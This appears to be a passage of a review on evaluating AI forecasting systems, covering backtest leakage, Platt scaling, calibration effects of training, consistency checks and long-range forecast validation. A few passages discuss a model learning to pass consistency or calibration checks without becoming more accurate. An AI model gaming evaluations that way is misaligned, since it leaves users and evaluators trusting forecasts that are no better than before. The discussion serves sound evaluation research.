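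The researchers therefore checked how much the flagged results mattered. Removing them changed the score of a version of the system without the supervisor and recalibration from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on questions with five or more flags raised the score to 0.1166. This is good evidence that the flagged leaks had little effect, but the flagging model missed 9 of the 25 real leaks in the sample. It also looked for explicit knowledge of the outcome, so it wouldn't detect hindsight that affected only how the search engine ranked pages.

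Another of their experiments shows how badly unnoticed leaks can distort a backtest. The researchers tried several language models inside the same system on a harder set of 322 prediction markets, with five forecast dates each. An open model from OpenAI scored 0.1076, better than the market's 0.1106. The researchers then found that 17% of its searches had leaked information about the event, affecting 57% of the questions, and called the apparent success a mirage. The regular AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258 on the same set, clearly worse than the market.

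Alur and colleagues also ran a live test, which rules out leaks. In August 2025 they collected forecasts on open prediction markets for a week, without showing the system any market prices. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. The system scored 0.1002 on them and the market scored 0.1111. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart, and all of them settled within about 11 days of the forecast. They chose the live markets by the same rules as the 322 in the backtest, where the system had trailed the market. So there is no sign that the backtest overstated the system's accuracy, and its performance didn't collapse on new questions as FiveThirtyNine's did.

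*AI forecasting in 2026* points out that the live test compared the system with a market, not with superforecasters. The review considers the AIA report's parity claim the best of those based on backtests, but accepts none of them as conclusive. It also notes that several developers whose systems did well in strict backtests later did well live, so backtests can help developers choose between versions of a system even if they can't prove that one matches the best humans.

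### How Platt scaling works

Both systems owed their apparent lead to Platt scaling, the most common way to recalibrate an AI forecaster. It converts a forecast p to a corrected forecast p′:

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−[a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b]))

The formula uses the logarithm of the odds, so 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes ln 4. The number a moves forecasts away from 50% or towards it, and b shifts them all towards yes or towards no. With a = 1 and b = 0, the forecasts stay the same. Analysts usually choose the values of a and b that would have given past forecasts the best log score.

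The AIA Forecaster uses a = √3, or about 1.73, and b = 0. This changes a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, to about 92%, or odds of about 11 to 1, because 4 to the power of 1.73 is about 11. With b = 0, the formula is the same one that forecasters use to extremise the average forecast of a human crowd.

Alur and colleagues chose a value above 1 because their system hedged. One question was whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle a month later. The underlying model used the record's 14-year history to estimate that it had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but then lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unknowns. A system that does this regularly will be underconfident, and moving all its forecasts further from 50% brings them closer to the observed frequencies.

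Recalibration can improve scores substantially. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of bots in two of Metaculus's 2025 tournaments by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. A forecaster would gain about 0.016 by removing a 13-point calibration error on every question. The gain on yes-or-no questions is also about as large as the superforecasters' lead over the best AI systems on ForecastBench in March 2026, though the questions were different.

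Platt scaling can correct forecasts that are consistently too cautious, too extreme, too high or too low. Like any recalibration, it can't add resolution, and it makes some forecasts worse. If a system forecasts 60% and the event doesn't happen, its penalty is 0.36. Stretching with a = 1.73 moves the forecast to 67% and raises the penalty to 0.45. Alur and colleagues conclude that better research matters more than recalibration, because the correction helps only when the original forecast is on the right side of 50%.

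### When a fitted correction fails

A fitted correction relies on future forecasts being wrong in the same way as past ones. Alur and colleagues tested this by fitting corrections on an older set of questions from another study and applying them to ForecastBench. They also fitted corrections on ForecastBench, leaving out each question in turn. They compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can fit any curve that never slopes downwards.

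| Correction | Fitted on the same question set | Fitted on a different question set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Platt scaling kept about half of its gain when it was fitted on one set of questions and tested on another, and isotonic regression kept about a seventh. The fixed value of √3, which the researchers took from a theoretical paper, scored 0.1076, better than any method they fitted on the other questions.

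A change in the mix of questions can make a correction wrong even if the system stays the same. Suppose that when a bot says 70%, economic events happen 85% of the time and political ones happen 55% of the time. Last year, 90% of these forecasts were about economics and the rest were about politics, so 82% of the events happened, and the fitted correction turns 70% into 82%. This year, half are about politics and 70% of the events happen. The original forecasts would have been calibrated overall, but the corrected ones are 12 points too high. A separate correction for each topic would avoid this, but each one would need its own large record.

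A correction that works for one system can also be wrong for another. Alur and colleagues describe language models as too cautious, but the leading models in Nel's Kalshi study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), were overconfident. Nel gave five models each question with its settlement rules and told them that they should be right about 70% of the time when they were 70% confident, but they were still miscalibrated. Averaging forecasts tends to make the result too cautious, which may partly explain why the AIA Forecaster, which averages ten, errs in that direction.

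If an overconfident model forecasts 90% for an event that has a 75% chance, a good correction would use a = 0.5. The AIA Forecaster's setting would instead turn the 90% into 98%. A developer who switches to a new language model and keeps the old correction runs the same risk. If the new model is already calibrated, stretching its 80% forecasts to 92% worsens their expected Brier score by about 0.014, nearly as much as the average Metaculus bot gained.

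Corrections fitted to human forecasts don't always work well on new questions either. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online prediction markets systematically overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. The study fitted corrections to over 11,000 markets that had settled before 2025 and tested them on later ones. For the final prices of markets about the creator's own goals, the Brier score fell by only 1.5%, from about 0.141 to 0.139. For prices one day after a market opened, a correction fitted to all the markets together lowered the score by 2.5%.

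### Training and calibration

Developers would rather have a model that is calibrated to begin with, and how they train it makes a large difference. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that after the model's initial training on text, its confidence in its answers to exam questions matched how often it was right. Further training, which included rewarding the kinds of answers that people preferred, made it much less well calibrated. That kind of training rewards answers that people like without checking whether the model's 70% answers are right 70% of the time. Alur and colleagues think it probably also caused the hedging they saw.

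Training models to reason can cause similar damage. Developers typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that this never penalises a guess. A model that is 30% sure of its answer gets the same reward for being right as one that is 95% sure. The paper found that such training makes calibration worse, and proposed asking the model to state its confidence and subtracting a Brier penalty:

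reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a chance q of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is

q − (c − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (c − q)²

The model does best by stating its true confidence, c = q, which gives an average reward of q². Since q² rises with q, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The same reward therefore encourages both calibration and accuracy.

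The paper's proof covers any proper score with a limited penalty. The log score's penalty is unlimited, so using it in place of the Brier score can reward a model more for a wrong answer than for its best one. Suppose the best available answer has a 30% chance of being right. Under the log score, giving that answer with 30% confidence has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while stating 0% confidence in an answer certain to be wrong earns exactly 0. Under the Brier score, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.09, so the model has no incentive to give the wrong one.

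*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that this reward improved calibration, and *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination for reasoning problems. The improvement may not extend to every kind of question. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) measured calibration and discrimination separately for a small model trained with a Brier reward. Discrimination is the chance that the model is more sure of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On one set of trivia questions, the calibration error was about 16 points and discrimination was 83%, but on another they were 33 points and 67%.

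A model may already know the answers to trivia questions. To train it on real forecasts, developers can reward it with the negative Brier score once a question settles. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this with settled questions, then tested the models on 1,265 others from the prediction market Polymarket. The best model trained on the smaller of two question sets had a Brier score of 0.199 and a calibration error of 6.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about three points by chance on a test of that size, so some of the model's error was probably real. Correcting it would improve the Brier score only slightly, to about 0.195 if every forecast was off by 6.7 points. Better forecasters must therefore beat this model mainly on resolution.

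Settled questions are scarce, so other researchers have used software to write them. According to Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, one project generated tens of thousands of questions from news articles and rewarded a model for both accuracy and its Brier score. This appears to be OpenForecaster, the system from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). The project also tested calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question, but Xu et al. note that the system hasn't been tested in live trading or in tournaments against experts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Foresight-32B, a model trained on past questions, scored 0.179 on unseen Metaculus questions, better than the 0.211 of a much larger model without that training. According to the review, small models trained this way have come close to the previous generation of leading models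 but haven't matched the best of their own time.

Training on past questions creates a further leakage problem. A model trained on who won an election can use that answer on a later training question about who won the earlier primaries, which raises its score without making it a better forecaster. FutureSearch expects any naive version of this training to teach the model some past outcomes as well as some forecasting skill. Training on the questions in date order prevents the model from seeing the future, but Paleka and colleagues warn that it then practises only short-range forecasts, because it always knows what happened just before.

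*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids some of these problems by training on live questions. A model searches for evidence, makes forecasts, and receives its reward once the outcomes are known. After eight consecutive days of training, the researchers tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. They measured the Brier score and calibration error separately and concluded that training had improved the model's forecasts. However, the model could learn only from events that settled within those eight days.

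Single outcomes are also a noisy training signal. If an event with a 10% chance happens, a 60% forecast based on bad reasoning gets a reward of −0.16, while a correct 10% forecast gets −0.81, so training strengthens the bad reasoning. Xu et al. warn that this can teach a model to produce arguments that rationalise outcomes. Such errors should cancel out over enough independent events, but a few thousand questions about the same year's news may not cover enough independent events.

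Developers can reduce the noise by rewarding a model for agreeing with a market price or a crowd forecast, but the model may then learn the crowd's mistakes. Metaculus tried a milder version, adjusting a model's instructions to bring its forecasts closer to those of the site's crowd. The new instructions did better than the old ones when Metaculus measured them against the crowd's forecasts, but they scored lower in a live tournament of about 350 questions, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the old ones.

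Mistakes in the recorded outcomes are a particular problem for rare events. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% when software settles questions by searching the web. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 0.1% chance of happening and the software gets 2% of the outcomes wrong. About one event will happen, but the record will show about 21. A model trained on that record would learn to forecast about 2%, and it would look well calibrated in a backtest on the same record even though its forecasts were about 20 times too high.

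## Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

Every test described so far compares forecasts with outcomes, but a question about 2040 has no outcome yet, and by the time it does, nobody will still be using today's systems. Asking experts whether a forecast looks right doesn't help much either, because if a system forecasts better than any human, an expert who disagrees with it is probably wrong.

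Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) that evaluators test whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. In 2023, nobody could verify whether Argentina had a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. But a team can't win without surviving the group stage, so a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving that stage must have been wrong about at least one of those probabilities.

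The researchers also ran consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change either player's winning chances. Yet doing so changed the program's estimate of those chances by up to 69% in some positions. A superhuman system can therefore make mistakes that a beginner would recognise, so failing a consistency check doesn't show that a system is worse than people.

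### The main checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten checks. These are the main ones, with P standing for the probability the system gives:

| Check | What should hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 100% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same probability |
| Consequence | If A guarantees B, then P(A) is no higher than P(B) |
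| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) |

The consequence check also applies to deadlines, since anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035. Fluri and colleagues extended this to quantities by asking models to predict the men's 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, and some of the predicted records got slower over time. Testers ask the system each question separately so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another.

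### Measuring inconsistency by guaranteed profit

Suppose a system gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. If it traded at those probabilities, a trader could sell it a contract for 60 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1, making 10 cents whatever happens. If the two probabilities added up to 90%, the trader would buy both contracts instead.

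At fixed prices he could repeat this forever, and even a tiny inconsistency would be worth an unlimited amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market where prices move as people trade. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. This is the same as Metaculus's head-to-head score without the factor of 100, with the trader's prices competing against the system's forecasts. The measure of inconsistency is the largest profit a trader can guarantee. If the system says a for an event and b for its negation, this is

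guaranteed profit = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

In the example, the trader moves the 60% to about 55% and the 50% to about 45%. If the event happens, he loses 0.086 on the first contract and gains 0.096 on the second. If it doesn't, he gains 0.117 on the first and loses 0.106 on the second. Either way he makes about 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed.

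The same gap produces a larger guaranteed profit when the forecasts are near 0 or 100%. Forecasts of 89% that an event will happen and 1% that it won't also add up to ten points less than 100%, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057, because the first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second puts that chance at 1%. The threshold is still lenient for rare events. If a system gives a disaster a 0.1% chance of happening and a 99% chance of not happening, the second forecast implies a 1% chance of disaster, ten times the first, but the guaranteed profit is only 0.005, so the system passes. Checking forecasts of disasters would require a stricter threshold.

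An inconsistency also reveals a minimum for a system's error before any question resolves. If two forecasts that should add up to 100% add up to 110%, they must be off by an average of at least five points. Yuan, Alur and colleagues ran this check in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), testing GPT-5.1 with a news search tool on ForecastBench questions from mid-2026. The sum of its forecasts for an event and its negation typically differed from 100% by about 22 points. A gap that large must add at least 0.012 to its expected Brier score, averaged over the questions and their negations. For comparison, superforecasters led the best AI systems on ForecastBench by 0.017 in March 2026.

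GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and newer systems may do better. De Neufville writes that AI forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, but still sometimes misapply probability. Even an agent that understands this rule can break it if it answers each question without seeing the others.

### Whether consistent systems are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that software had generated from news articles. All of them were settled after the models' training data ended and by September 2024. A language model turned these into groups of related questions, and an automated check rejected groups with faulty logic. The researchers then tested 15 simple forecasters built from eight language models without search tools. They tested most of the forecasters on 5,000 groups.

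The table shows how strongly guaranteed profit correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Metaculus and Manifold questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
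| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check correlated strongly with accuracy on both question sets, but several other checks barely correlated with it on the news questions. The sample is also small, with only 15 forecasters, all closely related. Even if they had been independent, a measured correlation of 0.49 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.8.

Models that forecast better also tend to be better at other tasks. Paleka and colleagues compared the models' Brier scores with their error rates on a college-level multiple-choice exam and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. By the first measure of inconsistency, the ten consistency checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than this exam, which involves no forecasting. A second measure, which compares each inconsistency with what random noise would produce, predicted accuracy better,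 with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. To show that consistency reveals something beyond general ability, researchers would have to compare systems that are about equally capable in other ways.

The conditional check may partly measure whether a system understands conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test around late 2025.

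None of this evidence covers long horizons. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that settle by 2028. Once those questions settle, researchers can check whether the systems that were more consistent in 2024 were also more accurate several years ahead.

### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

The trader's final prices are a consistent set of forecasts, so Paleka and colleagues tried replacing the original forecasts with them. GPT-4o mini had a Brier score of 0.185 on the news questions. Repairing its forecasts this way improved the score to about 0.175 with the paraphrase check and about 0.172 with the expected evidence check, but worsened it to between 0.201 and 0.204 with the negation check. The researchers concluded that repair doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

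The Brier score covered only the original questions, which may explain the negation result. If the model was worse at answering negated questions, as seems likely, the repair mixed a worse forecast into a better one. This is compatible with the trader's guaranteed profit, which means that the repaired pair of forecasts always has a better total log score across both questions than the original pair.

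Yuan and colleagues give an example in which making forecasts consistent can make one of them worse. A system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right. The simplest repair changes both forecasts to 45%. If the right probabilities were 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it wrong. The second improves by more, but that doesn't help someone who only needs the first.

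The researchers tried to avoid this by examining the reasons behind each forecast. For each ForecastBench question, one language model wrote a set of related questions, and GPT-5.1 researched and answered all of them. A smaller model then read the forecasts and the reasoning together and revised the forecasts. It had been trained to be accurate and consistent without moving too far from the original forecasts. The researchers tested it on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026.

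| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in negation and partition errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

(Partition errors occur when the probabilities of several outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, don't add up to 100%.)

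The two methods that removed every inconsistency were less accurate than the two that left some. When the researchers withheld the written reasoning from the trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining the evidence found for related questions, and much less from making the forecasts consistent. Leaked information about the outcomes may also have inflated the improvement, because the search tool relied on date filters and the trained model received the results of many more searches than a single forecast uses.

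### Passing the checks without knowing anything

A system that assigns 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used, including the negation, paraphrase, consequence, and/or, and expected evidence checks, even though its forecasts contain no information about the future. It fails the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. On the news questions, the three checks it fails were the ones whose guaranteed profits correlated most strongly with accuracy.

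A slightly more careful system could pass all ten checks by treating every basic event as an independent coin toss and calculating everything else from that, giving "A and B" a 25% chance and "A or B" a 75% chance. Passing every check shows only that a system's forecasts are consistent with each other, and a system whose forecasts followed from a detailed but false theory of world politics could pass just as easily.

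A system could also learn to pass consistency checks without becoming more accurate. The language model in the last row of the table removed every measured inconsistency and made the forecasts worse. Doing better on one check can mean doing worse on another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, the share of pairs whose probabilities added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share of paraphrased questions whose answers differed by more than 20 points rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

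Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency might exploit the measure in this way. They suggest choosing checks at random during training, or having another AI system write the checks that the model is most likely to fail. Calibration tests have a similar problem, since an ignorant forecaster can also learn to pass them. A tester should therefore hold back some kinds of check from the developers, and treat a failure as far stronger evidence than a pass.

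### Agreement between forecasters

Testers can also ask several forecasters the same question, or ask one system repeatedly, to see whether the answers agree. Repeated runs of one system mainly measure noise. If Yuan and colleagues took a plain average of the ten runs, the 6.6% improvement implies that a single run of GPT-5.1 typically differed from the system's average forecast by about ten percentage points. Asking the same question twice may therefore produce rather different forecasts.

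A system can make the same mistake every time it runs, so close agreement between runs doesn't mean the forecast is right. Fluri and colleagues asked their models exactly the same question four times, and found that random variation explained less than 20% of the large disagreements between paraphrases. The models were mostly reacting to the wording, so a tester who only repeated the question would have missed most of these disagreements.

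Agreement between different forecasters seems more convincing. In the first section's example, two AI systems and a superforecaster all put the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040 between 5 and 10%. Astral Codex Ten also asked the two AI systems, from FutureSearch and Preseen, how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. The blogger, whose movement is funding work towards such a treaty, rejected both forecasts because he thought the question was too unusual for these systems.

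He admits he had a personal reason to disagree with the forecasts, but he was right that their agreement didn't settle the matter. Any two forecasters who think something is very unlikely will give probabilities within a few percentage points of each other. The treaty forecasts differ by only 1.2 percentage points, but one is more than twice the other, which would matter a great deal to a donor deciding whether to fund the project.

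The forecasters also share much of their information. According to the Hindustan Times, AI forecasters use the same general-purpose language models as the rest of the industry, and they read the news much as people do. Two companies' systems might therefore have learned from mostly the same text and found the same articles about failed cold vaccines. If those articles are too pessimistic, both forecasts will be too low. The superforecaster probably read similar articles, and she may have used AI to find them.

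If the errors of different AI systems have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three systems reduces error only as much as averaging 1.15 independent ones. Averaging even a thousand reduces it only as much as averaging fewer than 1.25. Disagreement between systems is still informative when their errors are correlated. If one system gives a probability of 7% and another gives 40%, at least one of them must be badly wrong, whatever they have read.

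Agreement between forecasters is stronger evidence when they have different information. The Hindustan Times reports that Mantic gives its system specialised data from behind paywalls, and that some developers combine language models from several companies. Researchers could measure how often two systems make the same mistakes on settled questions, though the rate might differ for questions about 2040.

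### Comparing AI systems with experts

Human experts have different training and may know things that nobody has published, so their agreement with AI could be better evidence. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that surveys experts about American democracy, made such a comparison possible in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It published forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of the Metaculus crowd, and for six events it also had forecasts from its own experts.

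Mantic's system made its forecasts on 16 June, almost six weeks before the experts' deadline, and the Metaculus figures date from 11 August, so differences between the forecasts could reflect news that came out in between. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because a system with search tools may have read the Metaculus forecasts or earlier surveys of the same experts.

Bright Line Watch also gives two versions of the expert forecasts for the six events, the median and a version corrected for pessimism. If the correction is right, an AI system that matched the uncorrected median would have reproduced the experts' pessimism.

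For questions with several possible answers, the group used the average expert forecast instead of the median so that the probabilities would add up to 100%. Medians can fail this consistency check even if every expert passes it. Suppose one expert gives three possible outcomes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a second gives them 10%, 60% and 30%, and a third gives them 30%, 10% and 60%. Each expert's forecasts add up to 100%, but the median for each outcome is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%.

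### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger et al., 2021) proposes a way to reward people for forecasts that nobody can check soon. The organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters and ask the members of each group to predict the other group's median forecast. They can score everyone as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about 2100.

This works if each forecaster expects the other group to be skilled and to be looking for the truth. Her best guess at their forecast is then usually her own honest estimate, so she has a reason to research the question carefully. The groups must not communicate or have an easier way to match each other. For example, if everyone expects everyone else to say 50%, they can all say 50% and get perfect scores.

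The method also assumes that nobody has important information that the other group lacks. Suppose a forecaster has evidence that a disaster has a 20% chance, but expects the other group to miss this evidence and forecast 5%. If her penalty is the squared difference between her forecast and theirs, she expects a penalty of 0.0225 for honestly forecasting 20% and none for forecasting 5%.

If developers rewarded an AI forecaster for predicting what superforecasters would say, it would learn to imitate them. If it had more foresight than they did, using its extra knowledge would lower its score. ForecastBench's original method of scoring unsettled questions against the crowd had the same flaw. Developers could replace the superforecasters with a second AI system, but two copies of the same model could predict each other almost perfectly while making the same mistakes. The two systems would need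 different training and sources, and a record of mostly unrelated errors on settled questions.

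## Whether a good record carries over to long-range, rare and conditional questions

Most of the questions in an AI forecaster's record settled within a few months. The people with the most at stake often have different questions. A foreign ministry, for example, may want to know how likely a war is in the next ten years and whether a security treaty would make it less likely. If the ministry trusts a system because of its record, it assumes that good calibration on short-range, ordinary questions carries over to long-range, rare and conditional ones.

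A good record may not carry over to other kinds of questions, even if it is large and free of leaks. Calibration depends on the events being forecast as well as the forecaster, so a system can be calibrated on one set of questions and not on another. Suppose a system gives 90% to 300 events. Of these, 200 settle within a month, and 188 of them happen. The other 100 take a year, and 82 of them happen. The system is underconfident about the next month and overconfident about the next year, but the errors cancel. Overall, 270 of the 300 events happen, so its calibration curve looks perfect at 90%. A user who asks only about events a year away will find that its 90% forecasts fail 18% of the time instead of 10%.

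### Long-range questions

Errors cancelled in much the same way in one of the few studies to score forecasts over 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. Some forecasters specialised in these subjects and the rest were well-educated generalists.

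| Topic and horizon | Share of cases that changed | Brier score for always forecasting that share | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
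| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The middle column is a demanding baseline because it uses shares that nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear specialists still beat it at 25 years, with half its score. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to the cases where a country went nuclear and 9% to the cases where it didn't. On questions about borders, specialists had no advantage, and by 25 years neither group was much better than the baseline.

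Specialists and generalists had a typical calibration error of around five percentage points on both topics. The nuclear specialists did better because their resolution was twice that of the generalists, 0.046 compared with 0.023. A government that compared only the two groups' calibration would not have known whose long-range forecasts to use.

Forecasts about nuclear weapons were on average two points too high and forecasts about borders were two points too low, so a pooled average would show almost no error. The ten-year nuclear forecasts were right on average but the 25-year ones were six points too high, so anyone who checked the record after ten years would have missed the error.

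The study is encouraging, but it rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, so more careful ones might have done better. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They also extrapolated their accuracy curves to longer horizons, estimating that border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50% after a little over 50 years, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after 100. Each curve is based on only three horizons, and always saying 50% is a very weak benchmark for events that rarely happen.

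A more recent project, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, tried to connect short-range accuracy with long-range judgement directly. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about catastrophes by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had settled. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. As individuals, though, neither group beat a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

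The institute had hoped to learn whose views about 2100 deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks. The most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the others. This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over long horizons, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. Noise may also have hidden a modest correlation, since accuracy on 38 questions, several of them about the same trends, is an imprecise measure of skill. But the result does rule out the simplest use of a short-range record, which would be to check which way the best forecasters lean on the distant future. More of the tournament's questions settle in 2030.

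AI forecasters have no long-range record. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment, in which researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast what came next. Li and colleagues showed that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work, so researchers would have to train one only on old text. That model would probably be much weaker than today's systems because there is less old text to learn from.

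Some long-range forecasts can't be scored even after their date arrives. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has looked at historical long-range forecasts, points out that many were too vague to score, and that a government agency may stop measuring the relevant quantity before the date. The question about halving the rate of colds by 2040 already has a measurement problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, output from FutureSearch's system included a warning that the United States doesn't routinely track colds across the whole population, so a real halving might be hard to prove.

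### Rare events

A forecaster who gives a disaster a tiny probability will nearly always look right. The 1997 group also forecast the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists said 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the generalists said 13% and 18%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists got the better Brier score, 0.01 compared with 0.06. If one had broken out before 2007, the generalists would have done better, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.85. Nobody can rerun history to see how close that came to happening. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for such questions because it penalizes complacency more heavily than the Brier score does.

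Near misses offer some information about events that didn't happen. The researchers asked which alternatives to the history of 1997 to 2022 were at least moderately plausible, and found only one in their nuclear data, an Iranian bomb. Counting Iran as a nuclear power from 2008 slightly increased the specialists' lead over the generalists. It would also have raised the share of cases that changed within 25 years from 12% to about 17%, removing most of the six-point error in the 25-year forecasts. The apparent consistent bias may therefore have been largely luck. But the researchers judged plausibility informally and with hindsight, and a different panel might have picked other near misses.

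Forecasters can also predict near misses, since these happen more often than disasters. Suppose a country has 20 serious false alarms in 40 years and none leads to war. A system might forecast the false alarms very well, but that wouldn't show how often they lead to war. Even if each had a 14% chance of leading to war, there would be about a 5% chance of getting through all 20 safely. At one false alarm every two years, the history is compatible with a yearly risk of war anywhere from almost zero to about 7%.

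Another approach is to split a disaster into steps that happen often enough to test. If a disaster requires three steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, its probability is 0.1%. Testing that number directly would take thousands of questions, but about 85 independent ones are enough to tell a 10% step from a 20% one. However, errors in the steps multiply. If the right probability for every step is 20%, the disaster has a 0.8% chance, eight times the forecast. The later steps are also hard to test in the right circumstances, because they matter only after the earlier ones have happened. For example, a power cut during a war may last far longer than the ordinary power cuts in a forecaster's record.

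Splitting a forecast into its conditional parts can reveal errors that the combined probability hides. Tetlock and colleagues imagine one forecaster in 1997 who gives the North Korean regime a 20% chance of surviving ten years and, if it survives, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. Another gives it a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of getting the bomb. Both forecasts imply an 18% chance of a nuclear North Korea, so scoring that number can't distinguish them. The regime's survival or collapse would show that at least one of them was badly wrong.

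Pooling works for small probabilities too. If a system gives each of 1,000 dams a 0.2% chance of failing in a year, its forecasts imply about ten failures over five years, and 30 would be strong evidence against them. This checks the average risk but not whether the system distinguishes dangerous dams from safer ones. It also covers only the kinds of events in the pool, so an excellent record on dams, factory fires and bank failures is little evidence about the system's forecasts of nuclear war, which has no large group of similar events.

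Comparing a forecaster's short-range and long-range probabilities gives a rough check that doesn't require knowing the outcome. A constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century, because the chance of avoiding it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times. The specialists' 5% for ten years would compound to 40% over 100 years, which is exactly what they said on average. The generalists' 13% would compound to 75%, but they said only 42%. Averages hide differences between individuals, and the risk may not be constant, so this gap doesn't prove a mistake. A user could run the same check on an AI forecaster in minutes, but passing it would show only that the system's forecasts for different periods are consistent with each other.

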